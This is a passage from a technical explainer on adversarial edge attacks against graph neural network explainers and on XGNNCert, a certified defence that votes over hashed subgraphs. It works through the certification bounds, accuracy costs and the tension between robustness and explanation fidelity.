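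It isn't clear how much the explanations contributed to this. Removing links between dissimilar nodes is already a defence, as in Jaccard edge removal. Applying the same rule to randomly chosen edges would show whether the explainer helped find the fake ones. The experiment also began with nodes known to be under attack. A defender usually doesn't know which nodes these are, and explaining a prediction for a node that isn't under attack will mark genuine edges. GISExplainer is also slow, taking an average of 3,154 seconds on Cora in a timing test on five nodes.

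An attacker who expects this kind of check has a reason to fool the explainer as well as the model. GEAttack (2023) is designed to do both. According to *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, its inner loop simulates the explainer's search for a mask, and its outer loop uses gradients through that search to choose which edges to change. Unlike GXAttack, GEAttack is meant to make the prediction wrong.

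Suppose one fake edge would raise the probability of the wrong class by 0.30 but get a mask score of 0.9, while another would raise it by 0.20 and get a score of 0.1. An attacker who cares only about the prediction would choose the first edge, but one who subtracts half the mask score from the gain would choose the second, because 0.20 − 0.05 is greater than 0.30 − 0.45.

Li and colleagues describe GEAttack differently, as placing its added edges within the explanation. That would make the edges easier to find, which doesn't fit well with an attack meant to get past explainers used as detectors. On either description, a defence that kept the prediction correct would prevent part of what GEAttack is designed to do, but it might do nothing against an attack that isn't designed to change the prediction.

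### How XGNNCert limits the damage

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded to their own earlier attacks with XGNNCert, a method for graph classification presented in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*. It certifies that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction or replace more than a stated part of the explanation. It makes many versions of the graph, runs the GNN and the explainer on each, and combines the results by voting.

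It first assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the two nodes' numbers into a random-looking number. Version $i$ of the graph contains only the real edges in group $i$, so adding or deleting an edge alters only one version.

These versions would be almost empty. The main experiments used 70 groups, and graphs in one artificial dataset, SG+House, have about 16 edges on average, so at most 16 of the 70 versions of such a graph can contain a real edge. XGNNCert therefore adds filler to each version by choosing about 30% of the other groups and inserting every pair of nodes in them as an edge, whether or not that edge exists in the real graph. An attacker can't alter the filler, because it doesn't depend on the real edges. Without the filler, explanation accuracy on SG+House fell from 0.725 to 0.053 and the method could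 not certify any changes.

The GNN classifies each version, and the class with the most votes wins. The explainer then scores the edges in every version that voted for the winning class, and each edge in the top 30% of a version's scores gets one vote. The final explanation is the $k$ real edges with the most votes.

Suppose 48 versions vote for "causes mutations" and 22 vote against. If an attacker changes $M$ edges, at most $M$ versions change. In the worst case, each of these switches its vote from the winner to the other class, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and a tie goes to the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

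$$M \leq \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{48 - 22 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 12$$

After 12 changes, the vote is still at least 36 to 34. A thirteenth could make it 35 to 35.

The explanation has its own limit. Suppose it contains three edges with 20, 17 and 9 votes, and we want at least two of them to remain. The attack succeeds only if two other edges enter the top three. These can be real edges outside the explanation or absent edges that the attacker could add. If the top two of these other edges have 10 and 8 votes, the one with 8 would have to overtake the original edge with 17.

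Each changed version can take one vote from the original edge and give one to the rival. Leaving ties aside, the two edges are therefore safe as long as

$$17 - 8 > 2M$$

which allows four changes. The certificate for the prediction and explanation together uses the smaller of the two limits, so it also covers four changes. If we wanted all three original edges to survive, the edge with 9 votes would have to stay ahead of the rival with 10. It is already behind, which could happen if that rival is an absent edge, so the method could not guarantee any changes.

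On SG+House, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two edges of the explanation would survive up to 6.2 changed edges on average. Li and colleagues describe these surviving edges as correct, but the theorem assumes that the original explanation was correct. In their default setting, about 73% of the edges XGNNCert marked on this dataset were correct. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who delete edges from the explanation.

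Li and colleagues then tried their 2024 attack on XGNNCert and on V-InfoR, an explainer designed for graphs with noisy or adversarial edges. Changing two edges outside the explanation replaced 48% to 84% of V-InfoR's explanations on the five datasets, but at most 7.4% of XGNNCert's. V-InfoR has no certificate, and they don't say how much its explanations vary without an attack.

### What the guarantee costs

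The table compares XGNNCert, using 70 groups, with an ordinary GCN and PGExplainer on unattacked graphs. SG+Diamond and SG+Wheel are artificial datasets like SG+House, but with different planted patterns. The other two datasets contain molecules, and the planted explanations are benzene rings in one and the combination of fluoride and carbonyl groups in the other.

| Dataset | Explanation accuracy, ordinary | Explanation accuracy, XGNNCert | Prediction accuracy, ordinary | Prediction accuracy, XGNNCert |
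|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| SG+Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.935 |
| SG+Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.900 |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Li and colleagues say that XGNNCert maintains the accuracy of the original explainers and classifiers when the number of groups is suitable. This is fair for SG+House and SG+Diamond, but on the fluoride and carbonyl molecules, explanation accuracy fell by 30%, from 0.531 to 0.373. Reducing the number of groups to 50 raised it to 0.452, but with fewer groups the guarantee generally covers fewer changes.

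The accuracy of 0.571 on SG+Wheel is weak evidence that the explainer found the wheel. A wheel has eight edges, and the average graph in that dataset has about 14, so a random choice of eight edges would be right about 57% of the time. The real level of chance is probably lower, since graphs that contain a wheel should have more edges than average.

XGNNCert runs the explainer about 70 times for each graph, although the runs can happen in parallel. The filler also takes memory. A molecule with 21 atoms has 210 possible pairs of atoms, so the filler adds about 63 edges to each version and 4,400 in total. For a graph the size of Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, the total would be about 83 million. Node classification would also need a different way of splitting the graph, because every version would have to preserve the neighbourhood of the node being classified. The citation and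 Amazon graphs in the 2025 benchmark are all used for node classification, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

XGNNCert may also explain the same molecule differently when its atoms are renumbered, because its hash function uses node numbers to split the molecule. Over five random numberings, the standard deviation of average explanation accuracy was 0.007 on Benzene and 0.037 on the fluoride and carbonyl molecules. But the explanations of individual molecules can change even when average accuracy stays the same.

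Li and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of their main tests because it was too unstable. When they ran it five times on the same graphs, two runs differed in 37% to 77% of the edges they marked, depending on the dataset. This instability would also make GNNExplainer a poor basis for a certificate.

### A robust prediction may have no short explanation

If a certificate guarantees that no set of up to $M$ edge changes can alter the predicted class, then deleting an explanation with $M$ or fewer edges can't alter it either. The label version of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, which counts how often deleting the explanation changes the prediction, is therefore zero for every such explanation, however good the explainer is.

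The results on SG+House may already include examples. The average certified size was 6.2, and certified sizes are whole numbers, so at least one graph must have a certified size of seven or more. A house has six edges, so if such a graph contains a house, an attacker could delete the whole house and the predicted class would provably stay the same. An explainer that marked the house would match the planted answer, even though the prediction did not depend on having those edges.

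The classifier may be relying on node features instead. In an average SG+House graph, at least 54 of the 70 versions contain no real edges, so features and filler must determine the votes on those versions. Gosch and colleagues found a model that became robust by ignoring the graph, and this would be a certified form of that behaviour. The conflict is less severe for the probability version of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, because deleting the explanation can still lower the model's confidence. It doesn't apply to explanations in terms of features when the certificate covers only edges.

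The same limit applies to counterfactual explanations, because both they and evasion attacks depend on finding a small change that would reverse the prediction. Zhang and colleagues' ATEX-CF, the source of the earlier loan example, uses this similarity to build counterfactual explanations with attack methods.

In that example, Alice needed one more connection to get a loan. Suppose the bank makes its model more robust by retraining it so that adding up to two connections never changes a decision, which makes it harder for applicants to cheat with fake ones. "Get one more connection" would no longer be a correct explanation for Alice, because any counterfactual explanation that only adds connections would now need at least three. Her explanation would therefore be longer and harder to follow.

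For a certified model, this trade-off is unavoidable whenever the attacker and the explainer can make the same changes. An uncertified defence might not have this effect, since it may stop a few known attacks while other small changes still reverse a prediction. Running ATEX-CF on the same GNN with and without each of the benchmark's defences would show whether the defences make its counterfactual explanations longer.
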